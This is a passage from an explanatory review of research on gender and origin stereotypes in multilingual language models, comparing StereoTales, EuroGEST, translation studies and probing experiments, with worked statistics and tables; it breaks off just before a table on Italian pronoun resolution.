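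They then counted, for each model, the number of languages in which each association appeared. About half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. Harmless ones, such as older people being retired, tended to appear in more. A smaller group of associations appeared in all ten languages. It included the link from administrative support jobs to women, which is the researchers' clearest example of a gender stereotype, and links from poverty to disability and from conservative politics to retirement.

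"About half" probably overstates how local the associations are. Each model wrote only 36 stories per language for each fixed value, so the tests could easily miss a moderate association. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an association is equally strong in all ten languages but the test has a 25% chance of detecting it in each. The number of languages in which it shows up then follows a binomial distribution. Among associations detected at least once, the share found in at most two languages would be

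$$\frac{P(1)+P(2)}{1-P(0)}=\frac{0.188+0.282}{1-0.056}\approx 0.50$$

In this example, half of the associations look local although none of them is. Failing to detect an association in Italian is therefore weak evidence that Italian lacks it. The real associations surely vary in strength, and the example does not show that the finding is an illusion. The researchers found a similar pattern in all 23 models, but this does not rule out the problem, because every model wrote the same small number of stories.

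Combining the models also changes the count. Of the 236 harmful associations that met the criteria for the language comparison, 171 appeared in Italian in at least one model, 170 in Dutch, 157 in Arabic and 150 in English. Italian and English must therefore share at least 85 (171 + 150 − 236). An association that one model shows only in Dutch and another only in Italian is local for each model but shared by the two languages.

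Le Jeune and colleagues also combined the models and measured how evenly each association was spread across languages. About 22% of all associations, harmful or not, were concentrated almost entirely in one language, and 15% were spread almost evenly over all ten. Combining the models has the opposite weakness, because an association is added to a language's list even if only one model makes it. The true share of local associations is uncertain but probably well below half.

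The best evidence that stereotypes change with culture comes from a different test. Before running it, the researchers listed the majority and minority groups they expected to matter in each language, by origin and religion. They predicted that models would make more harmful associations about a group in the languages where it is a minority. Models made more harmful associations about Latin Americans in English than in the other languages, and only one of the 23 models showed the opposite. Dutch stories had more harmful associations about people from the Middle East, and French and Italian stories had more about people from sub-Saharan Africa. Missed associations would not produce these particular matches between language and group.

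Several other predictions showed no clear effect, and the researchers found more harmful associations about Christians, not fewer as they had predicted, in the seven languages where Christianity is the majority religion. Even so, the successful predictions are good evidence that the language of a prompt changes which groups a model stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues call the models "cultural chameleons". They did not run the same test for gender, which would be harder to design because women are not a local minority among speakers of any of the ten languages.

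### Languages that resemble one another

If stereotypes follow culture, languages from neighbouring countries should share more of them. To check this, Le Jeune and colleagues divided the number of harmful associations that two languages share by the number that appear in either. This ratio, the Jaccard index, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

French, Italian and Dutch formed the clearest group. The researchers randomly resampled the 236 associations 1,000 times and regrouped the languages each time. These three ended up together in 81% of the runs, and no other set of three did so in more than 24%. Spanish and Portuguese formed a weaker pair, ending up together in about 41% of the runs.

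French and Italian are Romance languages that mark a person's gender on many adjectives, while Dutch is a Germanic language whose adjectives are the same for women and men, so neither language family nor grammar can easily explain why the three are similar. A shared culture is a plausible explanation, and the three share a stereotype about immigrants, among other things. But part of the similarity between Italian and Dutch could come from the length of their lists, which were the longest, because long lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of 170 out of 236 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.56, compared with 0.47 for two lists of 150.

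The countries where the stories are set, or where their characters come from, explain some of the other patterns. The table shows where the main characters come from in the seven European languages, leaving out those whose origin is unclear.

| Prompt language | Europe | Latin America | North America | North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 78% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Italian | 59% | 11% | 4% | 9% |
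| Dutch | 47% | 13% | 3% | 15% |
| French | 31% | 12% | 9% | 24% |
| Spanish | 9% | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| English | 4% | 37% | 33% | 2% |
| Portuguese | 3% | 80% | 2% | 2% |

Spanish and Portuguese are European languages, but the models mostly used them to write about Latin Americans, so their similarity in StereoTales is weak evidence about Spain and Portugal. English stories were about Europeans even less often than Spanish ones. Finding out what models associate with women in Lisbon or Dublin would require prompts that place the character there. Ukrainian stories were about Europeans most often, but Ukrainian did not group with French, Italian and Dutch, so the results don't support a single European pattern either.

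The change of characters can make a stereotype about one group look like a stereotype about another. The surprising harmful associations with Christians are an example. In English, 46% of the Christian characters came from Latin America, 78% had low incomes and 42% did manual work. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that the associations were really about poor immigrants, whom the models had generated as characters when the prompt included the word "Christian".

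A Portuguese prompt about "a woman" may lead a model to describe a working-class Brazilian, while the same prompt in Dutch may lead it to describe an office worker in Utrecht. If the first woman cleaned houses and the second managed a team, the difference might come from class and country more than from beliefs about women. Researchers could separate these explanations by fixing the character's country, income and gender and changing only the language.

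### Raters, authors and prompts

All 247 people who rated the associations for harmfulness lived in the United Kingdom, and about 90% were white. Each association received about eight ratings and counted as harmful if the median was at least 4 out of 5. Le Jeune and colleagues chose raters from one country to get consistent answers, and they acknowledge that such raters may miss stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise. A British rater might not recognise a Ukrainian stereotype about village women. Missing such stereotypes would make the list of harmful associations too short in the other languages. The choice of raters does not affect the earlier step of finding the associations, so other researchers could show the same associations to raters in Kyiv or Rome.

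Six of the seven researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems for other businesses. It has a commercial interest in showing that popular tests miss problems and that firms should test in several languages. The company has released the stories, code and ratings so others can check the results. The design does not look arranged to favour one answer, and the researchers report the predictions that failed.

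The wording of the prompt may matter more than the authorship. It called for "many details" about the character's background, such as religion, education and housing. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story do not request such details. Fitting them into 200 words may lead a model to use stock characters, so the associations could be stronger than in ordinary use.

In a separate set of prompts, Le Jeune and colleagues also added a sentence about fairness. A request to write with "fairness and objectivity" made almost no difference. An instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of associations from 393 to 327, and the number of harmful ones from 94 to 81. The overall reduction was statistically significant, but the reduction in harmful associations could be due to chance.

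### Direct answers about five groups of traits

Urman and colleagues tested for gender stereotypes about personality, which StereoTales left out. They examined 24 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian, the last two of which EuroGEST does not cover. For each trait, the models could answer with a woman, a man or a nonbinary person.

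The traits came from scales that psychologists had already validated, meaning earlier research had checked whether the items on each scale measure the same thing. They fell into five groups: agency, communality, dominance, weakness and giftedness. Dominance differs from agency because it concerns control over other people, and someone can be ambitious without being domineering. Communality is separate from weakness because a kind person need not be weak. A test that combined those two would mix a compliment to women with an insult, even though a language could have one stereotype without the other. Giftedness concerns exceptional ability, which is narrower than the everyday competence that many other tests measure.

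Direct questions about weakness could also avoid a problem the GENDER.ED post describes, which is that EuroGEST may mix up weakness with physical strength. They can ask who is weak without using a sentence about lifting a heavy box.

Urman and colleagues found that traditional gender stereotypes persisted, but their strength varied. Associations with nonbinary people varied substantially between languages. The researchers conclude that gender bias depends on the language, the model and the kind of trait, and is not a "simple, measurable construct".

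The results for women and men support a moderate version of the view that stereotypes change. The traditional pattern persisted across languages, but its strength varied. Some of that variation may reflect how well the models handle each language. The result for nonbinary people is stronger evidence against one shared set of stereotypes. It may reflect cultural differences, but it may also partly reflect how common the word is in each language. "Nonbinary" is common in recent English text, and its equivalents are probably rarer in Albanian or Serbian. A model may avoid answering because the term was rare in its training data, even if it has no stereotype about nonbinary people.

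The team also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. If a model gives answer $i$ the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the scores for "woman", "man" and "nonbinary person" in answer to a question about kindness are 2, 1 and 0. These numbers are invented, and they give the following probabilities:

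| Temperature | Woman | Man | Nonbinary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but leaves their order unchanged. Urman and colleagues report that the associations did not come from the sampling procedure and conclude that they are deeply embedded in the models' parameters. This rules out a few unlucky random answers as the cause of the pattern, but the phrasing of the question could still have an effect because the scores depend on it. Temperature also matters when comparing studies. In the example, the same model gives the nonbinary answer about ten times as often at the highest setting as at the lowest.

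In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose a pronoun with and without a little extra context that should have made no difference. The extra context changed the choices a great deal, and their correlation with cultural stereotypes weakened or disappeared. Translation changes every word of a question, so some of the differences between, say, Czech and German answers could come from the particular translations. Testing several versions of each question in each language would show how much of the difference they explain.

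### How far the results contradict a shared set

The studies mostly agree on the direction of the main stereotypes. Rowe and colleagues report the same strongest stereotypes across the languages in EuroGEST. Urman and colleagues found that traditional stereotypes persist, and the link between administrative work and women appears in all ten languages of StereoTales. No result in either of the 2026 studies shows a language in which models generally associate caring with men and leadership with women.

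The researchers disagree about strength mostly because they compared different things. EuroGEST's main comparison ranks the stereotypes within each language, and languages can share a ranking even if the stereotypes vary in strength between them, as Urman and colleagues found. Because of this variation, a developer cannot measure the bias in English and assume that it is equally strong in Czech.

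The best examples of local stereotypes in StereoTales are about immigrants, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. Strong gender stereotypes found in only one or two languages would more directly contradict the view that languages share gender stereotypes, but there is so far no evidence of local stereotypes about women and men. Such stereotypes may be rare, or StereoTales may have missed them because it recorded no traits and used few stories per language.

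The methods can also give different results for the same model. Sentence likelihoods can reveal a slight preference, but an association has to be strong to stand out in stories. If women were 50% of a model's characters overall and 55% of its nurses, the lift would be 1.1, far below the threshold of 2. The pooled analysis in StereoTales would leave out that preference even if the model had it in every European language. Answers to direct questions measure something different, because a model may have learned to choose a neutral option when a question sounds like a test of prejudice.

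The dispute as EuroGEST frames it does not cover nonbinary people, because each of its sentence pairs has only a masculine and a feminine version. Results for nonbinary people show why agreement between models is different from agreement between languages. When Le Jeune and colleagues pooled the ten languages in StereoTales, all 23 models linked nonbinary characters to the arts. Urman and colleagues compared the languages separately and found the clearest differences between them in the results for nonbinary people.

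## The view that common tests mismeasure stereotypes

The arguments for shared and for varying stereotypes both rely largely on test scores being accurate. Critics reply that a score can indicate the wrong gender or fall because a model knows a language poorly, and that different kinds of test often give different results. If they are right, scores may be similar across languages because the test has the same flaw in each, and some of the differences may come from the measurement.

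### A trait and its opposite

A minimal pair is two sentences that name different groups but the same trait. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues argue in *The Missing Minimal Pair* that researchers must also vary the trait, because a model can prefer the same group for a trait and for its opposite. Their example uses the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024. The table gives the average log-likelihood per token of two endings, after "Boys" and after "Girls".

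| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

Both differences are negative, so each row links its adjective to girls. A researcher who tested only the first row would report that the model goes against the stereotype, while one who tested only the second would report that it follows it. The columns are easier to interpret. The model gives "good" a higher probability than "bad" after "Boys", and a slightly lower one after "Girls".

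The first of the paper's two metrics subtracts one row from the other. If $x$ is the log-likelihood of "good at math" and $y$ that of "bad at math", then

$$B=(x_{\text{boys}}-x_{\text{girls}})-(y_{\text{boys}}-y_{\text{girls}})=-0.33-(-0.48)=+0.15$$

A positive result means that the model links being good at maths more with boys than with girls. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that makes both endings more probable after "Girls".

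The second metric uses mutual information, which measures how much one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the group reduces uncertainty about the ending, if "good" and "bad" are the only two options. For each group $g$, the share of "good" is

$$q_g=\frac{e^{x_g}}{e^{x_g}+e^{y_g}}$$

This gives 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls, with an average $p$ of 0.509. The mutual information is then

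$$I=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left[q_g\log_2\frac{q_g}{p}+(1-q_g)\log_2\frac{1-q_g}{1-p}\right]\approx 0.0010 \text{ bits}$$

The scale runs from 0 to 1, but realistic values are tiny. A model that split 55–45 for one group and 45–55 for the other would score only about 0.007 bits. For small differences between two groups, the two metrics are closely related:

$$I\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{8\ln 2}\,B^2$$

Doubling $B$ therefore multiplies $I$ by about four. Because $B$ is squared, $I$ doesn't show the direction of an association, and the model would also score 0.0010 bits if it linked girls with being good at maths to the same degree. Stepanova and colleagues recommend $I$ for comparing languages because opposite effects do not cancel out in an average. But a model would get the same average in a language where it reversed every stereotype as in one where it followed them all equally strongly, so a comparison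 of gender stereotypes needs $B$ too.

### How often the contradictions occur

To see how common such cases are, the team took English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese sentences from BiasShades, a release of the multilingual SHADES dataset. They kept between 158 and 194 stereotypes per language, dropping sentences whose wording depends on the group, such as "Working women can't be good mothers". Two language models then wrote paraphrases and opposites. The opposites couldn't just add "not", because language models handle negation badly. Native speakers accepted more than nine in ten of those they checked.

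The researchers tested nine versions of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model and language, 17–30% of the stereotypes showed a contradiction. This range covers all the stereotypes in the dataset, including those about nationality and age. The paper gives no separate figure for gender.

The paper's main text describes the 17–30% as contradictions, where a model prefers the same group for a trait and its opposite, but a figure caption describes them as reversals, where adding the opposite reverses the direction of the bias. Reversals are rarer. If boys had scored −0.48 for "good" and −0.33 for "bad", both scores would favour girls, but so would the difference between them, so the bias would not reverse. Two unrelated random scores would favour the same group half the time but produce a reversal only a quarter of the time. Single pairs therefore do much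 better than random numbers if 17–30% is the share of contradictions, but only about as well if it is the share of reversals.

The corrected scores still depend on wording. When the team split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves and ranked the stereotypes by mutual information in each half, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.68 in English, 0.63 in Russian and 0.60 in Spanish. The team calls this moderate robustness, which is enough to describe a large set of stereotypes but too little to conclude much about one stereotype from one sentence.

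The corrected scores for gender hardly differed between languages. Almost no model had a significantly stronger or weaker gender association in Russian or Spanish than in English. The main exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which had weaker associations in Russian. Stereotypes about people from particular regions varied more, and many models had weaker ones outside English. This matches StereoTales, where the clearest local stereotypes were about origin. However, only 98 stereotypes of all kinds were available in all four languages, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in gender stereotypes.

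### What this means for EuroGEST

Part of this objection does not apply to EuroGEST, because the ranks and inclination scores that Rowe and colleagues use account for a masculine default. A general preference for one gender, like Llama's preference for "Girls" in both rows, should therefore have little effect on either measure.

However, neither measure removes the topic effect. If a model gave higher masculine rates to all sentences about running a team, "My team trusts my decisions" and "My team ignores my decisions" would both look masculine. EuroGEST includes sentences like the first but no matching sentences like the second, so leadership would rank as highly masculine even if the model did not associate men with leading well.

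The list contains three rough pairs of opposites: strong and weak, rational and irrational, and tough and gentle. The first pair is the most useful, because models strongly associated strength with men, while weakness was neutral or leaned slightly towards men in most languages. If only the topic mattered, weakness should have leaned towards men as much as strength did. This difference is in the stereotypical direction, much like the +0.15 in the maths example. In Slovenian, all three European models clearly linked weakness with women.

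This is only a rough check, because the sentences about strength and weakness are not matched pairs. It also can't be applied to beauty, neatness, leadership or professionalism, which are among the strongest results in EuroGEST but have no opposite on the list. Adding a few hundred matched sentences about messy, unattractive or ineffective people would show whether these results reflect the trait or the topic.

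Comparing opposites works less well for occupations, because occupations such as "nurse" have no opposite. A researcher could compare "is a good nurse" with "is a bad nurse", but a model that made every nurse a woman would score zero on that test, because the comparison would remove the occupational stereotype along with the general preference.

### Low scores and weak language skills

A low stereotype score may mean that a model is bad at a language, not that it is fair. EuroGEST's higher scores in officially supported languages suggest this. Outside Europe, *PakBBQ* (2025) found that models' accuracy was 7 to 17 percentage points lower in Urdu than in English, and warns that tools built for English may underestimate bias in languages like Urdu.

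*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) is the most careful test of this problem so far. This is not the Kumar of the pronoun experiments described earlier. The study tests ten open models, each with 7 to 11 billion parameters, on 362 English items about gender, race, age and other categories. Kumar used Google Translate to translate the items into seven other languages, of which only Spanish and French are European. Each item offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. The score is the relative likelihood of the stereotyped one, so 0.5 means no preference.

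Kumar first measured how much the scores change when the language stays the same, by translating the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. This changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning.

| Version | Average score | Average distance from English | Models with a reliable drop | Correlation with English, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 0.536 | | | |
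| Reworded English | | 0.008 | 0 of 10 | 0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.519 | 0.017 | 1 of 10 | 0.32 |

The Spanish average differs from the English one by no more than rewording the English would change it, so the difference is not evidence that the models are fairer in Spanish. The French gap is larger, but the part that rewording could not account for nearly disappeared when the analysis included only faithful translations. The drops were clearer in Hindi, Korean and Swahili.

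The last column matters more for comparing languages, because a model can have similar averages in two languages but different preferences. One item describes an elderly woman setting up a smartphone, and the stereotyped continuation says that she needed constant help. Aya-23 8B scored this continuation 0.83 in English but only 0.32 in Spanish, where it preferred the version in which she managed alone. Qwen 2.5 7B scored it 0.93 in English, 0.72 in Spanish and 0.47 in French.

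The models' preferences were about as strong in Spanish and French as in English, whereas poor command of those languages should have made the preferences weak or unstable. When another model reworded the Spanish items in Spanish, the old and new scores correlated at 0.82, although the rewordings stayed close to the original and kept the words that distinguished the two continuations. Limiting the analysis to items where the models clearly distinguished relevant from unrelated continuations did not significantly change the drop. These checks are indirect, but they suggest that poor command of the language is at most part of the explanation, at least in Spanish. Kumar cannot tell whether the models hold different associations in each language or whether translation changed the items' meaning.

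Gender items had the largest average drop of any category, at 0.039 across the seven languages. Their scores correlated with English at 0.58 after rewording but only 0.20 after translation. Grammar probably contributes. For example, Spanish often leaves out the subject pronoun, and Kumar had to remove 13 Spanish pairs because the two versions had become identical.

The weak correlations between individual items are compatible with EuroGEST's similar rankings. EuroGEST averages about 155 sentences per stereotype in each language, which cancels out much of the variation between sentences. Its results are therefore more reliable for a whole stereotype, such as "women are beautiful", than for any one sentence.

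Some of the questions came from BBQ and had no answer in the text, so the correct response was "unknown". The models rated "unknown" above both groups on 4% of these items in English and 21% in Spanish. They may have been fairer in Spanish or less certain what the text meant, and a test that rewards "unknown" would count either as an improvement.

Simple programming errors can also distort results like these. In one common mistake, the program skips the first token of the continuation, which is the only token that differs between "He was exhausted" and "She was exhausted". In another, it swaps the "stereotype" and "anti-stereotype" labels in StereoSet, the benchmark that supplied most of the items. When Kumar deliberately put the labelling errors back in, English looked slightly anti-stereotypical and none of the differences between languages was reliable.

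### Direct questions and free writing

Even within English, changing the form of a test can change the result. Merzlyakova and colleagues turned the same BBQ questions into multiple-choice questions, rating scales and open questions. When the text clearly gave the answer, Llama 3.1 8B showed significant gender bias in the multiple-choice and rating versions but almost none in the open version. Gemma 3 12B had almost no net bias on these questions in the multiple-choice and open versions, but it leaned towards stereotypes when the text gave too little information. A researcher who used only one version could reach the wrong conclusion about either model.

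The gap can be much larger when a model writes something longer. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, studied the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but no European country. They asked 695 people who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks in their country, on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). Eight models, including GPT-5.1, then answered the same questions. The models also wrote scripts and other media about, for example, "an American person working as a medical doctor", and another model recorded the main character's gender.

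In their direct answers, the models mostly agreed with the people surveyed, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five models not adapted to a particular country. When the models wrote media, their scores shifted towards men by 0.72 points on average. Part of this shift comes from the scoring, since characters could only score −2, 0 or +2, while direct answers could also score −1 or +1. Putting both on the three-point scale reduced the shift to 0.54, which was only borderline statistically significant.

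The shift was very uneven across roles. The table gives some of the average scores for all eight models.

| Role | Direct answer | Media writing |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | +1.73 | +0.49 |
| Hairdresser | +1.37 | +0.48 |
| Playing with children | +1.31 | −0.52 |
| Household authority | −1.02 | −0.81 |
| Engineer | −1.27 | −1.05 |
| Legislator | −1.44 | −0.66 |

Roles that the models associated with women moved a long way towards men, while legislators and some other male-associated roles moved towards women. The averages for the 22 roles spanned 3.2 points in direct answers and 2.0 points in media writing. So in media writing the models wrote about more men but distinguished less between roles. This looks more like a masculine default than stronger stereotypes, although counting characters of unclear gender as 0 also narrows the range. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the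 models learned the pattern from film and television, which have about three male characters for every female one.

The results are weak evidence about European languages. The largest shifts were in Hindi (−1.36) and Yoruba (−1.27). The only European language in the study was English, where the shift for American characters was −0.44 and was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Only 30 of the survey respondents were American, though their answers closely matched US employment figures. Free writing does not always favour men, since GPT-5.4 wrote mostly female characters in StereoTales. The type of text, the language and the way the prompt describes the character may all affect which gender a model favours.

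The two tasks also measure different things. "Who most often does this in your country?" is a factual question, and a model that answers that most primary school teachers are women may be right. A script needs one main character, and employment figures don't determine whether that person should be a man or a woman. A model can therefore describe society accurately and still write mostly about men. With an instruction to include balanced representation, nearly all the models overrepresented women instead, and GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22.

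### Associations inside the model

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a model's associations and its answers can differ. It covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The test items came from a translated version of BBQ and covered gender and five other categories.

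Language models process text in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether a passage ended with the correct answer or the stereotyped one. The probes worked best in the middle layers. The researchers then estimated how strongly each layer affected the model's choice of answer, and found that the last layer had the most influence. The layer where probes worked best and the layer with the most influence were 36–53% of the model's depth apart.

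Information about a stereotype can therefore be easy to find at one point in a model without having its greatest effect on the answer there. This may be one reason different tests disagree, but the evidence has limits. The last layer is expected to matter most because it feeds directly into the answer. The probes may also have detected whether an answer fitted the passage, since the stereotyped answers were always wrong.

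The researchers also ran the probes on OLMo 7B, a model trained mainly on English. The probes scored 0.76 in English, where chance is about 0.5, but averaged only 0.56 in the other three languages. Probes on the three multilingual models averaged between 0.85 and 0.90 overall. This supports the concern about language skills, because a model with little training in Dutch seems to represent much less relevant information in Dutch.

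In a final experiment, the team broke the models' internal activity into separate features, some of which corresponded to ideas such as women or family roles. They switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in bias on sentences in English, Spanish and Dutch. Switching off a feature could lower or raise bias. Only 6–18% of the features had a similar effect in all three languages, and none had a similar effect across all social categories.

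The remaining features don't necessarily belong to one language. A feature counted as similar only if its effects varied by less than half their average size, and many effects were so close to zero that small random differences were enough to make a feature fail this test. The result still suggests that a change that reduces bias in English may have no effect on bias in Dutch, or may even increase it.

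## Whether occupations are more strongly gendered than personality traits

To compare how strongly language models gender occupations and personality traits, researchers have to vary both in the same sentences. One experiment did this with translations from English, and the job influenced the choice of gender more than the adjective did in Greek, German and Spanish. Most of the other evidence covers jobs or traits alone, on scales that do not match. EuroGEST has no stereotypes about occupations as such, and StereoTales recorded no personality traits, so neither can be used to compare the two. GEST scores correlate closely with scores from an occupation test in English models, but one kind of stereotype could still be much stronger than the other.

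### Jobs and adjectives in the same sentence

Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, wrote English sentences that leave a person's gender open, such as "The assistant finished the work", and recorded which gender the translations gave that person. They used US employment figures to choose ten jobs dominated by women, ten dominated by men and ten more balanced. They then put each of 15 adjectives in front of each of the 30 jobs, which gave another 450 sentences, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". Five adjectives were female-associated, five male-associated and five neutral, based on an earlier analysis of English text that measured whether each adjective appears in contexts more typical of women or of men.

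DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the open model EuroLLM 9B translated the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch in early 2025. The researchers labelled each translation by hand as male, female, neutral or wrong.

The four systems usually defaulted to the masculine, using it on average for 74% of the sentences in Spanish, 72% in Greek and 67% in German. For male-dominated and balanced jobs in these three languages, the masculine share was 87–93% whatever the adjective, and most of the other translations were errors. Adjectives made a visible difference only for female-dominated jobs. The table gives the share of sentences about those jobs that the systems translated with a feminine form.

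| Target language | Female-associated adjective | Neutral adjective | Male-associated adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 56% | 47% | 35% |
| German | 61% | 51% | 40% |
| Spanish | 54% | 42% | 32% |
| Dutch | 38% | 33% | 27% |

Replacing a male-associated adjective with a female-associated one raised the share of feminine translations by 21 or 22 percentage points in Greek, German and Spanish. Replacing the job had a larger effect. Across all the adjectives in these three languages, the systems used the feminine for about 46% of the sentences about female-dominated jobs. For the other jobs, at least 87% of the translations were masculine, so at most 13% were feminine, and the actual figure was probably close to zero.

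The two effects are easier to compare as odds, which divide the share of feminine translations by the share of all other translations. The job effect compares female-dominated jobs with all other jobs, using the conservative figure of 13%. The adjective effect compares female-associated with male-associated adjectives within female-dominated jobs only.

$$\text{job: }\frac{0.46/0.54}{0.13/0.87}\approx 5.7 \qquad\qquad \text{adjective: }\frac{0.57/0.43}{0.36/0.64}\approx 2.4$$

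Changing the job therefore multiplied the odds of a feminine translation by at least 5.7, while changing the adjective multiplied them by about 2.4.

The choice of job also affected the gender of the translation more than the choice of adjective did. Hackenbuchner and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates each word's effect with the others held constant, to the sentences about female-dominated jobs in Greek, German and Spanish. In German, the odds of a masculine translation were about 90 times lower for "housekeeper" than for "assistant". Among the adjectives, "pleasant" lowered the odds by 72% and "shy" by 52%, compared with a sentence that had no adjective. The only other adjective with a statistically significant effect was "stable", which the systems often mistranslated as the noun for a building that houses horses. No adjective significantly raised the odds of a masculine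 translation.

Some of the difference between jobs comes from vocabulary. The Spanish term for a housekeeper, "ama de llaves", is feminine, and the German "Reinigungskraft" (cleaner) can refer to anyone. A system that uses these words avoids the masculine whether or not it associates the job with women. Employment figures don't fully explain the differences either. In the United States, 92% of hairdressers and 85% of assistants are women, yet the systems were more likely to use the masculine for these two jobs than for any others in the group.

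The experiment also limited how much effect the adjectives could have. If a system translates nearly every "electrician" as a man, a male-associated adjective cannot raise the masculine share much, and a female-associated one has to overcome a strong default to change the translation. The choice of adjectives may have weakened their effect too. "Gentle" and "affectionate" are communal traits, but "artificial" and "stable" are odd descriptions of a person, and few people would link them to women or men. Words such as "caring" and "ambitious" might have made more difference.

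The experiment suggests that when a sentence contains both a job and a personality adjective, the job has more influence on the gender a model assigns. It does not measure how strongly a model genders a trait on its own, as in "I am emotional".

Even that result may depend on the type of sentence. Hackenbuchner and colleagues contrast it with a 2021 study by Jonas-Dario Troles and Ute Schmid, in which stereotypical adjectives strongly influenced the gender in translations. The sentences in that study mentioned two people and a pronoun that could refer to either, such as a "sassy cook", a teacher and "she". The adjective may matter more there because the system also has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. Two members of the GENDEROUS team had already combined jobs and adjectives in a study of English-to-Greek translation.

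Dutch is hard to compare with the other three languages because the researchers labelled 60–75% of each system's translations as neutral. Most Dutch job nouns cover women and men, and some feminine forms have a different meaning. "Boerin", the feminine of "boer" (farmer), usually means a farmer's wife. The researchers counted a noun as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it for all genders, but GPT-4o labelled most of the same translations as male. The Dutch results therefore depend heavily on how one classifies words like "boer".

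### Traits when the job stays the same

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, also used jobs and traits, although both of their word tests measure traits. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The team published the work at a workshop in May 2025 as Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025).

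In one test, the model picked ten words from a fixed list to describe a person such as "Ashley, who is a 20-year-old female doctor". Combining 20 jobs with three names, three ages and two genders gave 360 prompts per language. For each type of word, the researchers divided how often the model chose it for women by how often it chose it for men. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In an invented example, if a model chose "caring" in 60 of the 180 prompts about women and 40 of the 180 about men, the ratio would be 1.5.

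In all three European languages, the models used communal words such as "caring" and "patient" more for women, and words such as "ambitious" and "confident" more for men. They also used words for ability, such as "intelligent" and "skilled", mostly for men, though the difference was slight for GPT-3 in Spanish and ChatGPT in French. Every job appeared equally often with a woman and a man, so these differences cannot be due to the prompts giving them different jobs, such as nurse and engineer. Trait stereotypes may still partly grow out of occupational ones, as research on workplace discrimination suggests.

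The other test, which the researchers call gendered role selection (the role is a pronoun, not an occupation), reversed the question. ChatGPT had to complete sentences such as "___ is the most empathetic person I have ever seen" with "he" or "she". It mostly chose "he" for words about ability and ambition and "she" for words about appearance. Communal words hardly affected its choice, even though it had chosen them more often for women in the first test. The researchers ran this test in English, Chinese and Japanese, but not in French or Spanish, where adjective endings would have revealed the answer.

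The strength of a trait stereotype can therefore depend on whether the model is given the gender and supplies the trait, or the reverse. The word list also has problems. ChatGPT produced it by describing occupations, so it resembles the language of job advertisements. Its categories are loose: "meticulous" counts as communal, and "experienced" appears in two categories. The researchers then translated the list from English.

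Adding sentences such as "___ is the best hairdresser I have ever seen" to the pronoun test would be enough to compare occupations and personality traits in English. Zhao and colleagues did not do this, and their third test, about the topics of invented dialogues, measured neither directly.

### Tests of occupations alone

Basque doesn't mark gender, so a system that translates a Basque sentence about a hairdresser into Spanish or French has to choose a gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* compares these choices with employment figures for the Basque Country. It tests 15 systems in Spanish and 14 in French, using 1,827 sentences and a glossary of 78 jobs.

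The systems' choices followed the labour market only loosely. GPT-5 had the highest correlation in Spanish, at 0.49, so the share of women in a job accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its translations. Its correlation in French was 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4 had correlations of 0.19 in Spanish and 0.17 in French, and the small Llama 3.1 8B had 0.07 and 0.16. A system with a low correlation may still have stereotypes, because if it makes nearly every job masculine, its translations vary too little to follow the employment figures closely.

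The systems overused the masculine most for housekeepers. Women hold 96.5% of housekeeping jobs in the Basque Country, but the Spanish translations used masculine forms of "housekeeper" about 24 times as often as expected from the share of men. The figure is large partly because so few housekeepers are men. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, even a system that always used the masculine would use it only twice as often as expected. "Nurse" was the only job that several systems consistently translated in the feminine, and they overused the feminine only slightly.

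For Italian, Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, used job titles that have one form for both genders, such as "manager" and "insegnante" (teacher). Each prompt described two people and asked which one a pronoun referred to. In one, a manager and an assistant talked on the phone because "he" or "she" was late. The researchers combined five such situations with three pairs of jobs and varied the pronoun and the order of the jobs, which gave 60 prompts. They sent each prompt 30 times to both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, for a total of 3,600 answers. The table shows how often each model chose the more senior person.

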